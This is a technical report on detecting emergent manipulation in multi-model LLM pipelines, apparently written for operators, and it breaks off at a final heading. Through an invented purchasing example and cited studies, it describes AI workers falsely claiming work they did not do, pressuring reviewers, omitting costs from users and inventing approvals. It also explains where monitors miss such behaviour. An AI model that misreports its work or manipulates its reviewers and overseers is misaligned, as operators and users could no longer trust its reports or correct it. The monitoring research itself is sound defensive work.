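# Monitoring production LLM orchestration systems for emergent manipulation: signals, baselines and practical limits

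## Multi-model pipelines and what counts as manipulation inside them

A multi-model pipeline, or orchestration system, is a software service that uses several large language models (programs trained on text that can follow instructions and operate other software) to carry out one request. One model, the orchestrator, splits the request into parts, assigns each part to another model, called a worker, and combines the results. Some pipelines add a reviewer, a model that approves or rejects the others' work. Operators often store the messages that pass between these models, and those records might show that one model is manipulating another model or the user without anyone having instructed it to. Such manipulation is emergent, meaning that it arises from training or from the models' interaction and not from an outside attacker.

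*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout as a hub with spokes. The workers generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator splits it badly, everything downstream is affected. Elaborate versions are still uncommon. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them connect agents by design. Coding tools, which start workers in parallel, were an exception. Customer-facing systems tended to pass a query from a router to one specialist, often with only one agent active at a time.

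### One order for forty chairs

In an invented example, a purchasing assistant handles 100,000 requests a day with one orchestrator, four workers and one reviewer. An office manager asks it for forty desk chairs, for at most £6,000, with delivery by 20 November. The orchestrator writes four assignments. A search worker finds three suppliers, Northfield, Calder and Imber. A quote worker asks for prices and dates, a vetting worker reads the terms of sale, and a drafting worker writes the order. The orchestrator combines their reports into a recommendation, the reviewer checks it against the company's purchasing rules, and the office manager gets a message with a button to confirm. Each run, meaning one request carried from start to finish, takes seven model calls if no step repeats, so the system makes at least 700,000 calls a day.

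The stored record of a run is its trace. For the chairs it might look like this, with the model version, full input and full output saved at every model call:

| Time | Component | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | User | The request: forty chairs, £6,000, 20 November |
| 0.4 s | Orchestrator | Four assignments, one for each worker |
| 3.1 s | Search worker | Two web searches, their results, a list of three suppliers |
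| 9.8 s | Quote worker | Northfield quotes £5,800 for 18 November; the call to Calder times out; no call to Imber. Report: "I checked all three suppliers, and only Northfield can deliver by 20 November." |
| 14.2 s | Vetting worker | Northfield's terms; a note that returned chairs carry a 30 per cent charge |
| 17.5 s | Drafting worker | The draft order |
| 20.9 s | Orchestrator | The combined recommendation |
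| 23.0 s | Reviewer | "Approve", with one sentence of reasons |
| 23.6 s | Output | The message to the office manager |

The quote worker's report is false, as the whole row shows, but the orchestrator received only the report. A monitor, a program or model outside the pipeline that reads traces and raises alerts, can compare the information a sender had with what the recipient received. But it has no direct record of why the worker wrote the sentence.

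### Persuasion, error, flattery and attack

Manipulation is changing another party's decision by bypassing or misleading its judgement, for example through false claims, pressure or selective omission. Nearly all the literature behind this definition is about human targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can scrutinise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction and emphasises that the manipulated person does not fully know or understand what is going on.

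It is unclear whether a language model has judgement in this sense, but for a pipeline we can use the criteria the operator gave the model instead. The reviewer's job is to check an order against the purchasing rules. A message bypasses that check if it gets the order approved on a false premise or for a reason unrelated to the rules, whatever happens inside the reviewer.

The quote worker could argue hard for Northfield without manipulating anyone, provided it attached the quote and disclosed that Calder never answered. Misreading a date wouldn't be manipulation either, but it can ruin a run as thoroughly as a lie would, because an agent typically accepts a peer's flawed output uncritically and builds on it, as Reid and colleagues observe.

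Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the other party, is harder to classify. Suppose the orchestrator writes that Northfield looks like the obvious choice, and the vetting worker then drops its note about the return charge. The worker has followed the orchestrator's view, but omitting the note also helps to reinforce that view. Akbulut and colleagues mention a benchmark, DarkBench, that includes sycophancy among manipulative design patterns. Under the definition above, sycophancy counts as manipulation only when the flattery or omission changes a decision.

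An outsider could also cause the quote worker to write that sentence. Northfield's web page might contain hidden instructions telling any model that reads it to rule out competitors, an attack known as prompt injection. The worker's report to the orchestrator would be identical, but the stored tool result would contain the hidden text. Similarly, if an operator had instructed the worker to favour Northfield, the instruction would be in the worker's stored input. Neither case is emergent manipulation, and a full trace can often distinguish them from it.

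### Whether manipulation needs intent

Carroll and colleagues reviewed how other fields define manipulation and found that the definitions rest on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), is about manipulation of people by AI systems. Some of these elements are far easier to see in a pipeline trace than others.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats a behaviour as incentivised when it raises the reward a system receives in training. Traces don't record whether it did, and an operator who rents a model may never learn this. Harm is easier to see but comes late or not at all. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which occurs whenever a model tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome. If Northfield was the cheapest supplier anyway, the office manager lost nothing from the false report.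 Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A monitor with the same threshold would ignore most of what goes wrong in purchases as small as an order of chairs.

Some influential theorists define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss but still count as manipulation. In a pipeline, at least one form of covertness can be checked by testing whether the sender's message omits or contradicts something in its input that bears on the decision.

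Intent is the main difficulty in defining manipulation. According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), most philosophers who work on the topic require the manipulator to intend that the target do something, while showing too little concern for the target as an agent. Without the intent requirement, the definition would cover too much. In the paper's example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. Seeing the stranger bypassed Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger did not manipulate him. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adds a practical reason to keep intent, since it separates a chance effect from a systematic pattern.

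The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also collects arguments for a weaker requirement. Marcia Baron holds that people can manipulate without intending to lead anyone astray, if they aim to get another person to do something and are reckless about how. She adds that they may be unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. The case for a weaker requirement is stronger with software, because an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most can end up with one that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it.

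Several proposals try to preserve the useful role of intent without requiring a mental state. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural test due to Ward and colleagues: an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. An operator could try this on the quote worker with a replay test, which reruns a model on a stored input with one element changed. The operator would tell the worker that the orchestrator will accept any report, then check whether "all three suppliers" disappears. But the added sentence may also have other effects, such as making the worker's reports sloppier.

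On Michael Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator is negligent about whether its influence gives the target reasons, so manipulation can be unintentional. In the Cardiff University post, behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their reasoning and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. The page-testing algorithm meets the second condition, but the stranger's face does not.

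This last account suits monitoring best, since a behaviour that exists because it works should leave a pattern across many runs. As a working rule, a message is manipulative if no instruction in the trace accounts for it and it tends to move the recipient's decision by making a claim that the sender's own input contradicts, leaving out something in that input that matters to the decision, or applying pressure unrelated to the recipient's criteria. A model shows emergent manipulation when it sends such messages more often in situations where they benefit the sender. A worker that misreads dates will also sometimes rule out Northfield by mistake. If nearly all of a worker's mistakes help its own report get accepted, misreading alone probably doesn't explain them, but a lopsided fault in a tool still could, so a person has to check.

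The rule is rough, but some philosophers would tolerate that. The encyclopedia cites Anne Barnhill, who thinks that identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint often matters more than agreeing on a definition. One awkward case remains. Suppose the reviewer must approve any order below £3,000, and the drafting worker splits the chairs into two orders of £2,900. Every statement is true and the reviewer believes nothing false, so a monitor that compares claims with inputs will miss the split. Joel Rudinow describes a similar case, in which a malingerer gets into a psychiatric ward because hospital rules force a psychiatrist to admit him, though she sees through the act. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases.

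### Four directions

The quote worker's report is an example of a worker manipulating its orchestrator. The orchestrator relies on the worker's summary, so it is less likely to ask for more work if the worker claims to have done more than its tool calls show.

In the opposite direction, the orchestrator might write to the vetting worker, "The legal team has already cleared Northfield, so confirm its terms without a full check." The trace contains no message from a legal team, but the worker cannot discover this because it sees little beyond its own assignment.

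Any model in the pipeline can try to manipulate the reviewer. The drafting worker might add a line to the order: "Rejection at this stage will make the customer miss the delivery date." Suppose Northfield's quote stays open for another week and sending the order back takes a few seconds. Urgency isn't a criterion in the purchasing rules in any case, so the line serves to pressure the reviewer. Manipulation of the reviewer deserves particular attention because a misled reviewer's approval looks to everyone downstream like evidence that the work is sound.

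The last direction is from the pipeline to the user, as in "Northfield meets your date and your budget, and you can return the chairs within 30 days." All of this is true, but the message leaves out the 30 per cent charge that the vetting worker found. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues found that conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without explicit instructions on tactics. The experimenters had supplied the objective, so only the tactics were the agents' own.

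A single falsehood can also spread in several directions. The orchestrator, with no other information, may repeat "only Northfield can deliver" to both the reviewer and the user. Under the rule above, this is not manipulation, because nothing in the orchestrator's input contradicts the claim.

### How approval can teach it

Suppose a developer trains the quote worker by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more probable, and pays a reward of 1 whenever the orchestrator accepts a report and 0 otherwise. Calder's site is down, so a true report of three quotes is not on offer. The honest report (one quote, one timeout, one supplier not tried) wins acceptance 60 per cent of the time, because the orchestrator often asks for more. The false report wins acceptance 95 per cent of the time unless the orchestrator checks the tool calls. It does so with probability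 *c*, and then rejects the report. On average the false report earns

0.95 × (1 − *c*),

which beats 0.60 whenever *c* is below about 0.37. An orchestrator that checks fewer than 37 reports in a hundred is therefore training its worker to lie to it, and nobody needs to have written an instruction to that effect. These figures are invented. The worker needs no concept of lying either, since the wording spreads because it gets accepted, which is what the Cardiff condition asks for.

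Selection can have a similar effect when the model stays fixed, such as when an operator tries twenty versions of the quote worker's instructions and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate.

The best-known demonstration involves human approval. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about his group's experiments, Carroll (2024) describes further training a safety-trained model to earn a thumbs-up from users. The reward went up, and manipulative behaviour appeared, though very rarely. In one example, the system's memory recorded that the user had a drug addiction. The result supports the mechanism, but a model that gives approval may have quite different weaknesses from a person, and we cannot tell from evidence about people which messages would exploit them.

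### Why a run rarely has a certain label

The trace of the chair order shows that the quote worker's sentence was false, but it does not show whether the sentence was manipulation. The worker may have lost track of its own tool calls, which language models do, or training may have favoured the sentence because orchestrators accept it, and the text would be the same in either case.

It is also uncertain whether the sentence changed the decision. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the orchestrator might have settled for one quote anyway. Suppose the operator replayed the decision many times, and the orchestrator accepted the single quote in 75 per cent of replays with the false report and 30 per cent with an accurate one. Out of every 100 cases with the false report, 75 would end in acceptance, and between 5 and 30 of those would have ended that way with an accurate report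 too. The falsehood would therefore have caused 45 to 70 of the 75 acceptances, so the chance that it made the difference in the run in the table is between 60 and 93 per cent. More replays would make the 75 and 30 per cent estimates more precise, but would still leave a range unless the operator made further assumptions.

Counting suspicious phrases does not solve this problem. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Human judges can label traces, but a judge who requires intent and a judge who does not will label the quote worker differently, even if both read the trace correctly. In longer chains there may be no single message to label. Reid and colleagues point out that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the system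 as a whole produces behaviour that no agent shows alone.

Researchers who need reliable labels can instruct one model to mislead another and record which runs included that instruction, so they know what was attempted in each run. However, a detector that catches instructed manipulation may not catch a worker model that learned to manipulate because its outputs were approved when it did.

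## Statistics in the logs that could reveal manipulation

A signal is a statistic that an operator computes from many traces and that should take a different value when manipulation occurs. Signals are useful when it is hard to tell whether a single run is manipulative, because chance errors tend to average out over thousands of runs and habitual manipulation does not. General monitoring tools already compute such statistics. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to reproduce the logs of normal runs from durations, counts of tokens (word fragments), counts of tool uses and a numerical encoding of the models' text. It treats any run the network reproduces badly as suspect, which assumes that failures look abnormal. If the quote worker has falsely claimed since launch to have checked every supplier, the claim is part of the normal logs and the network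 will reproduce it well.

Signals aimed at manipulation therefore mostly compare two things that ought to agree, such as a report and the tool calls behind it.

### Replaying a decision with different wording

The drafting worker's line to the reviewer, "Rejection at this stage will make the customer miss the delivery date", matters only if it changes verdicts. To find out, an operator can collect stored orders that contain such a line, write a neutral version of each message that keeps the facts, and run the reviewer on both. The influence of the wording is

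approval rate with the original message − approval rate with the neutral message.

Pressure that works makes this number positive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer approves 82 per cent of 400 runs with the original message and 64 per cent of 400 with the neutral one, a difference of 18 points. If the operator treats the two sets as independent samples, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the difference) is

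√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 400) ≈ 0.031.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 12 to 24 points.

Pairing the runs is better. The operator uses the same 400 orders for both versions and compares each order with itself. Some orders obey every rule and pass with any wording, while others are £2,000 over budget and fail with any wording. Two separate samples could by chance contain different numbers of bad orders, which would distort the difference in approval rates. With paired runs that can't happen. The results might be:

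| | Neutral message: approve | Neutral message: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Original message: approve** | 240 | 88 |
| **Original message: reject** | 16 | 56 |

The 296 orders that received the same verdict under both wordings don't affect the difference. Of the other 104, 88 lost their approval when the wording became neutral and 16 gained it, so the influence is again (88 − 16) / 400, or 18 points. The standard error is now √(88 + 16 − 72² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.024, and the interval narrows to about 13 to 23 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the two verdicts agree more often.

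A reviewer may also change its verdict on identical input. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. Seven language model agents played Werewolf, a game in which players discuss who among them is secretly a werewolf and then vote to execute a suspect. The researchers saved each game at the start of every in-game day, rewrote one player's speeches in a different style, checked automatically that the content was preserved, and replayed the day. In control replays with unchanged speeches, 14 to 16 per cent of the votes still differed from the original game.

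The purchasing reviewer needs the same control. Suppose 60 of the 400 verdicts change when the operator reruns the original message, 30 in each direction. The flip rate, which counts changes in either direction, is then 15 per cent, so random variation could explain much of the 26 per cent flip rate in the paired results (104 of 400). It would not explain the 18-point difference, because the random changes cancel out. But that difference would be biased if the operator replayed only orders that the reviewer approved in production and counted the stored approval as the result for the original message. About 9 per cent of those orders (30 of 328) would be rejected on an unchanged rerun, and the operator would wrongly attribute those lost approvals to the neutral wording. The operator therefore needs to run both versions afresh.

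Across 4,335 replays of the Werewolf games, neither the range of a speaker's vocabulary and grammar nor its politeness changed how much the other players trusted it. The largest effect on votes was about 4 points before correction for the number of tests, and no effect on votes remained significant after it. But the experiment varied ordinary style, not pressure, and gave the speakers no chance to learn which phrases work on their listeners. Li and colleagues treated whole games, not single votes, as the independent units. If the 400 orders come from only 20 customers, the operator should likewise treat customers as the independent units, which will probably widen the interval.

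A neutral rewrite may remove information as well as pressure. Suppose the drafting worker writes, "Approve this now, because the price rises to £6,400 tomorrow." Changing that to "The order is ready for review" removes the urgency, but also the price rise, which matters because the budget is £6,000. Part of the 18 points would then be a sensible response to the missing price information. Li and colleagues had this problem when they rewrote speeches in an indirect style. Two researchers, who did not know which style each rewrite was meant to have, both judged the meaning intact in only one of 13 indirect rewrites, compared with 12 of 13 deferential ones, so Li and colleagues left the indirect style out of the experiment. The two researchers also agreed poorly on what counted as keeping the meaning. An operator could list the facts in each original message, check that the rewrite contains them,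 and compute the influence only from rewrites that do.

With false claims, the test may err the other way and find no influence at all, because putting "I checked all three suppliers" in a calmer tone leaves the false claim in place. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, keeping each answer fixed and varying the explanation attached to it. The judges rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7 per cent when there was a plain one, and 29.9 per cent when there were arguments built from 41 persuasion techniques. To measure the influence of a false report, the operator therefore has to replace the claim with what the tool records support, which in this case is one quote, one timeout and one supplier not tried.

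It also matters who writes the replacement. *Thought Branches* (2025), which covers sentences in a model's own reasoning rather than messages between models, reports that handwritten edits had effects close to zero, while alternatives sampled from the model itself had much larger ones. The handwritten sentences often read as out of place, and the models ignored or quickly overwrote them. The same could happen with handwritten messages, so an operator could instead sample twenty new versions from the worker model that drafted the original and use those that contain no pressure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method, C3, which holds the history before a decision fixed and samples alternative messages from one agent. An operator who controls the model's random choices can pair the runs more closely by replaying the model on the edited prompt with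 the same random numbers, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes, but an operator who rents a model usually can't do this.

A reviewer ought to respond to good reasons, so even a large, well-measured influence isn't a fault in itself. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) studies users who challenge an agent, and compares how readily the agent gives way to valid corrections with how readily it gives way to claimed authority, invented sources or repeated demands. A similar comparison for the reviewer would need both messages that give good reasons and messages that use these tactics.

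Replay is already routine in debugging. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes rewinding, editing and re-running as the standard way to measure an event's effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, executes every later step again, and looks for replacements that make the run succeed. Using replay to search a live service for uninstructed manipulation still appears to be only a proposal. The operator also can't directly replay the office manager's response, because the manager cannot forget the first message, and would have to show different versions to different users instead.

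### Reports against tool records

Finding the quote worker's false sentence took no replay, only a comparison of its report with its tool calls. A monitor can do this for every run. It extracts each claim that a worker makes about its own actions, looks for the matching tool call and result, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to check. The mismatch rate for a worker is

reports with at least one contradicted claim / reports with at least one checkable claim.

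*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes checking agents' claims against receipts for their tool calls. In its example, "You have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" implies that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that the emails concern the deadline. Ordinary code can verify the call and the count, but deciding whether the emails concern the deadline takes judgement. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes ProvenanceGuard, a system that splits an answer into factual claims and checks each one against the tool output it came from.

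This signal has stronger published use than any of the others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, worded neutrally and with no instruction to mislead. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Among those incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent of the final reports claimed a complete review and another 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file.

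Some of those agents passed work to subagents, so the setting resembles a pipeline. When the experimenters required six of the models to delegate, more runs touched every file. But when runs still missed files, 83 to 100 per cent of the reports didn't disclose the omission, depending on the model. The tasks were designed to be demanding, so these rates aren't a reliable estimate for purchasing.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no inference about intent, and they did not measure whether a reader of the report decided differently. Their results therefore show false reporting on a large scale, but not manipulation. As with misread dates, an operator could learn a little more from a lopsided pattern. If 57 of a worker's 60 mismatches in a month overstate its work, forgetting alone is a poor explanation, though the worker might still be repeating its assignment, which was to check all three.

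The main innocent cause of a mismatch between an agent's report and the log is an incomplete log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, lists this as one source of false labels, since an agent can seem not to have done a task when its tool calls and file edits happened outside the chat log. Reference answers can also be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), they contradicted the question in 38 per cent of the tasks that could be verified, which is a reason to compare reports with executed calls rather than with reference answers.

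An agent can also create the evidence that seems to support its claim. One agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) told its user that a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation, and entered both flights in a calendar as "confirmed". A monitor that used the calendar entry as evidence would mark the claim as supported, but only the airline's response can show whether the booking was complete.

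Omissions are harder to detect. To flag that the message to the office manager leaves out the 30 per cent return charge, a monitor needs some information about what matters to the decision, and tool records don't contain it.

### Approvals against an independent audit

A worker that has learned to please the reviewer will get more of its bad work approved than other workers do. The obvious measure is the reviewer's approval rate for a worker minus that worker's pass rate in an independent audit. If the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the quote worker's reports and auditors pass 70 per cent, the gap is 20 points, compared with 3 points for the vetting worker if its rates are 88 and 85 per cent.

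This comparison is unfair to weak workers. Let *t* be the share of a worker's output that is sound, *f* the share of unsound output that the reviewer approves, and *r* the share of sound output that it rejects. The approval rate is *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*f*, so

gap = (1 − *t*)*f* − *t r*.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports that a checking model rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs on retail tasks and 16 of 92 correct ones, so *f* is about 0.39 and *r* about 0.17. At those rates, a worker that is right 90 per cent of the time has a gap of −12 points and one that is right half the time has a gap of +11, even though the reviewer treats them identically. The better signal is each worker's *f*, the share of its failed outputs that the reviewer approved. This can also differ between workers without manipulation, because some errors, such as a misread contract clause, are harder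 to spot than others, such as a wrong date.

Researchers have used statistics closely related to *f* to study self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when judging. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an overestimation rate, which is how often a judge rules more favourably for a given model than the truth warrants, and compares the rate for the judge's own output with the rate for unrelated models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) subtracts how often a model's answers are actually better from how often the judge prefers them. Where no audit exists, other judges' scores can serve as the reference. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built on real scientific requests, takes the difference between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives other models, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the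 other judges' scores. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest judge on the panel, overrated itself by 0.83 points, roughly twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard.

A reviewer may favour a worker simply because both run on the same model, or because it prefers the worker's style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as a real but small effect that varies between judges and comes largely from style. In one study it covers, rewriting both answers in a single style reduced the effect by a third to a half. An operator could rewrite all the workers' reports in a single style and see whether the quote worker's advantage shrinks. If it does, style explains the advantage, but the worker may have acquired that style in training because reviewers approved it.

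Replacing the reviewer can change every worker's statistics at once. In a pilot on 100 problems, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own correct answers wrongly rejected 35 per cent of them, while a reviewer from a different model family rejected 2 per cent.

The audit is informative only if it doesn't rely on the agents' reports. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, planted a fault at one step of a simulated supply chain with six agents and asked another model to name the step. In one set of runs, when none of the agents had suspected the true step, the auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of cases from their reports and in 60.3 per cent from the raw documents. Deleting only the line in which each agent named a suspect raised accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent. But where the agents' suggestion was right, the same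 deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. For the chair order, the auditor would read Northfield's reply and the failed call to Calder, not the quote worker's account of them.

Auditors should also sample rejected work. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. If nobody reads the other 800, the reviewers could have found anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent of the acceptable papers. In the purchasing case, an audit of approved orders alone would give no estimate of *r*. Each approval must also apply to the version that the auditors see. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech start-up, notes that GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, can cancel an approval if the code later changes, but only where the relevant protection applies.

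Operators can also plant faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives reviewing systems 45 copies of papers with inserted errors and 15 clean copies for each collection of papers, to count both missed errors and false alarms. Planted faults make *f* and *r* easy to estimate, but they won't show how well a worker gets bad work approved unless that worker writes the report accompanying the fault. Using the gap between approvals and audits as evidence of emergent manipulation is still a proposal, and the audit size required depends on how rare the manipulation is.

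### Contacts and concentration

A pipeline's design determines which models may write to which. The quote worker reports to the orchestrator and has no reason to contact the reviewer, so a direct message between them would deserve attention. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw one graph of the contacts that a system's architecture allows and another of the messages and tool calls in each run, then look for links that the architecture doesn't allow. The simplest signal is the share of messages sent over links that are not in the design. They tested the monitor on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. These two case studies show that the comparison can work but give no useful estimate of how often it misses something or raises a false alarm.

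A software update that adds a route would produce the same change, and so would an out-of-date diagram. The graph of observed contacts may also be incomplete. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied code that AI agents had both written and reviewed, and they warn that people may have reviewed the same code without appearing in the data. In a pipeline whose software enforces the routes, unexpected contacts can't occur, so manipulation has to use the permitted ones.

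Where several workers compete for the same assignments, a worker that wins them by overselling itself would make the distribution of work more concentrated. Two measures of concentration are the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the workers' squared shares, and the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two workers' shares divided by twice the mean share. If an orchestrator divides work equally among four quote workers, the index is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If one worker gets 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, they rise to 0.52 and 0.45. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a decentralised AI network, gives formulas for both measures. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes applying the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to the assignments that agents receive.

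Measures of concentration can also rise because some models are more competent than others. In *DEALS* (2026), a router that gave more weight to quality shifted final tasks towards the strongest of three models, as it should. Imitation also raises these measures. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment on song popularity with 13 language models. When the models could see earlier choices, the average Gini coefficient rose from 0.446 to between 0.706 and 0.794. Concentration can also vary with the number of agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.20 for the distribution of effort among 8 agents and 0.39 among 512.

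Estimates of concentration are unreliable when the pool of workers is small. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) found a Gini coefficient of about 0.58 for agents' scores in a live competition, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.72, so even a fairly large change could go unnoticed. Measured concentration also depends on which stage of the assignment process the operator counts. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of language models choosing freight carriers, the top three carriers received 46 per cent of first choices but 39 per cent of all offers, because busy carriers turned loads down and the offers went to others. A quote worker that wins every first choice could also look unremarkable in the final assignments if it is often at capacity. Concentration is suspicious mainly when a worker's share of first choices grows but its audited quality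 doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested that combination as a sign of manipulation.

### Urgency, authority, flattery and favours

Some manipulative messages can be recognised by their wording. A worker might express urgency ("this has to go out today"), claim authority ("the legal team has cleared it"), use flattery ("your checks are always so thorough") or appeal to reciprocity ("I accepted your last correction, so please accept this order"). The signal is the share of a worker's messages that contain such wording, counted with a word list or another language model.

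Marker counts have revealed AI persuasion of people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines covert AI agents that took part in Change My View, an online debating forum, during a field experiment that was later stopped. The agents cited outside authorities in 74.8 per cent of their comments and personal experience in 64.7 per cent, far more often than human members do. A purchasing pipeline has no human norm to compare against, so the operator would have to compare a worker's marker counts with its own past counts or with those of other workers.

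Among models, the markers are less good at distinguishing speakers with something to hide. In werewolf games run by Li and colleagues, 87 per cent of the werewolves' potentially offensive remarks were blunt, against 88 per cent for ordinary villagers, even though the werewolves had a secret to protect. The kind of message made more difference, with speakers softening 18 per cent of recommendations but only 1 per cent of questions. If customers start asking a worker for more recommendations, its marker rate may rise even if it softens each type of message as often as before. Counting markers separately for each type of message avoids this. A real deadline also makes a worker write urgently, and a new model version can change the tone of every message at once.

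Rhetorical markers can influence a model's decisions. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to wrong solutions of maths problems, and all 14 models that graded them were susceptible, frequently giving higher scores. But a low count of markers is weak evidence that a message will not sway a model. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, threats had the most rhetoric of the 41 persuasion techniques and dense information had the least, yet they reduced the rejection of wrong answers by similar amounts (15.2 and 14.4 points). Across all the techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the reduction.

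Markers are more useful for choosing which messages to examine by other means. For example, a claim that the legal team has approved something can be checked directly against the trace, and a line about urgency can be tested by replay.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes contains a stated purpose, which every other signal lacks. If the quote worker's reasoning said, "The orchestrator will ask for more unless I say that I checked all three", a person could label the run with some confidence. The operator can count the runs in which a sender's reasoning contains a plan to mislead the recipient, and the runs in which the reviewer's reasoning gives weight to something outside the purchasing rules, such as the line about the delivery date.

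Logs often contain no reasoning to count because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they include it only if the system explicitly exposes it. The trace of the chair order has just one sentence of reasons, from the reviewer. Innocent reasoning about the reader is also common. An agent that writes "The reviewer will look for the delivery date, so I'll put it first" is planning to influence the reviewer, but in a legitimate way. A monitor that flags every mention of the recipient would also flag agents that are just writing carefully.

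The reasoning text also doesn't have to match what produced the decision. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes testing this by replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one, rerunning the agent from that point and checking whether the answer changes. The finding about handwritten edits in *Thought Branches* applies here, so an unchanged answer may only mean that the model ignored a clumsy insertion. *Correction or Manipulation?* instead records whether an agent that gives way to a user acknowledges the user's influence. Since a model can yield to pressure without mentioning it, reasoning text with no sign of manipulation doesn't show that a run was free of it, and a count of explicit plans to mislead is best read as a minimum.

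### The signals side by side

| Signal | Directions it can cover | Data needed | Main innocent cause | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of wording | Any model to the reviewer; between orchestrator and workers | Full stored inputs, the same model version, neutral rewrites, unchanged reruns | The rewrite removed a relevant fact | Tested in a game; proposal for live services |
| Mismatch between report and tool records | Worker to orchestrator; pipeline to user | Reports and complete tool calls with results | Work done outside the log | Measured in twelve models on file reviews |
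| Approval of work that fails an audit | Any worker to the reviewer | Verdicts on exact versions; a random audit of approved and rejected work from raw records | Shared model or preferred style; errors that are harder to spot | Measured for self-preference; proposal for manipulation |
| Unexpected contacts | Any model to any other | Permitted routes and a log of all messages | A new route after an update | Two case studies |
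| Concentration of assignments | Worker to orchestrator | First choices and audited quality for each worker | The best worker gets the most work | Measured in groups of agents; proposal for manipulation |
| Language markers | All four | Message text, sorted by type of message | Real deadlines; a different mix of tasks | Measured for persuasion of people; proposal for pipelines |
| Stated reasoning | All four, from the sender's side; only models as recipients | Reasoning text, where the system exposes it | Ordinary thought about the reader | Used in experiments; proposal for live pipelines |

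## What probability theory says about finding rare manipulation

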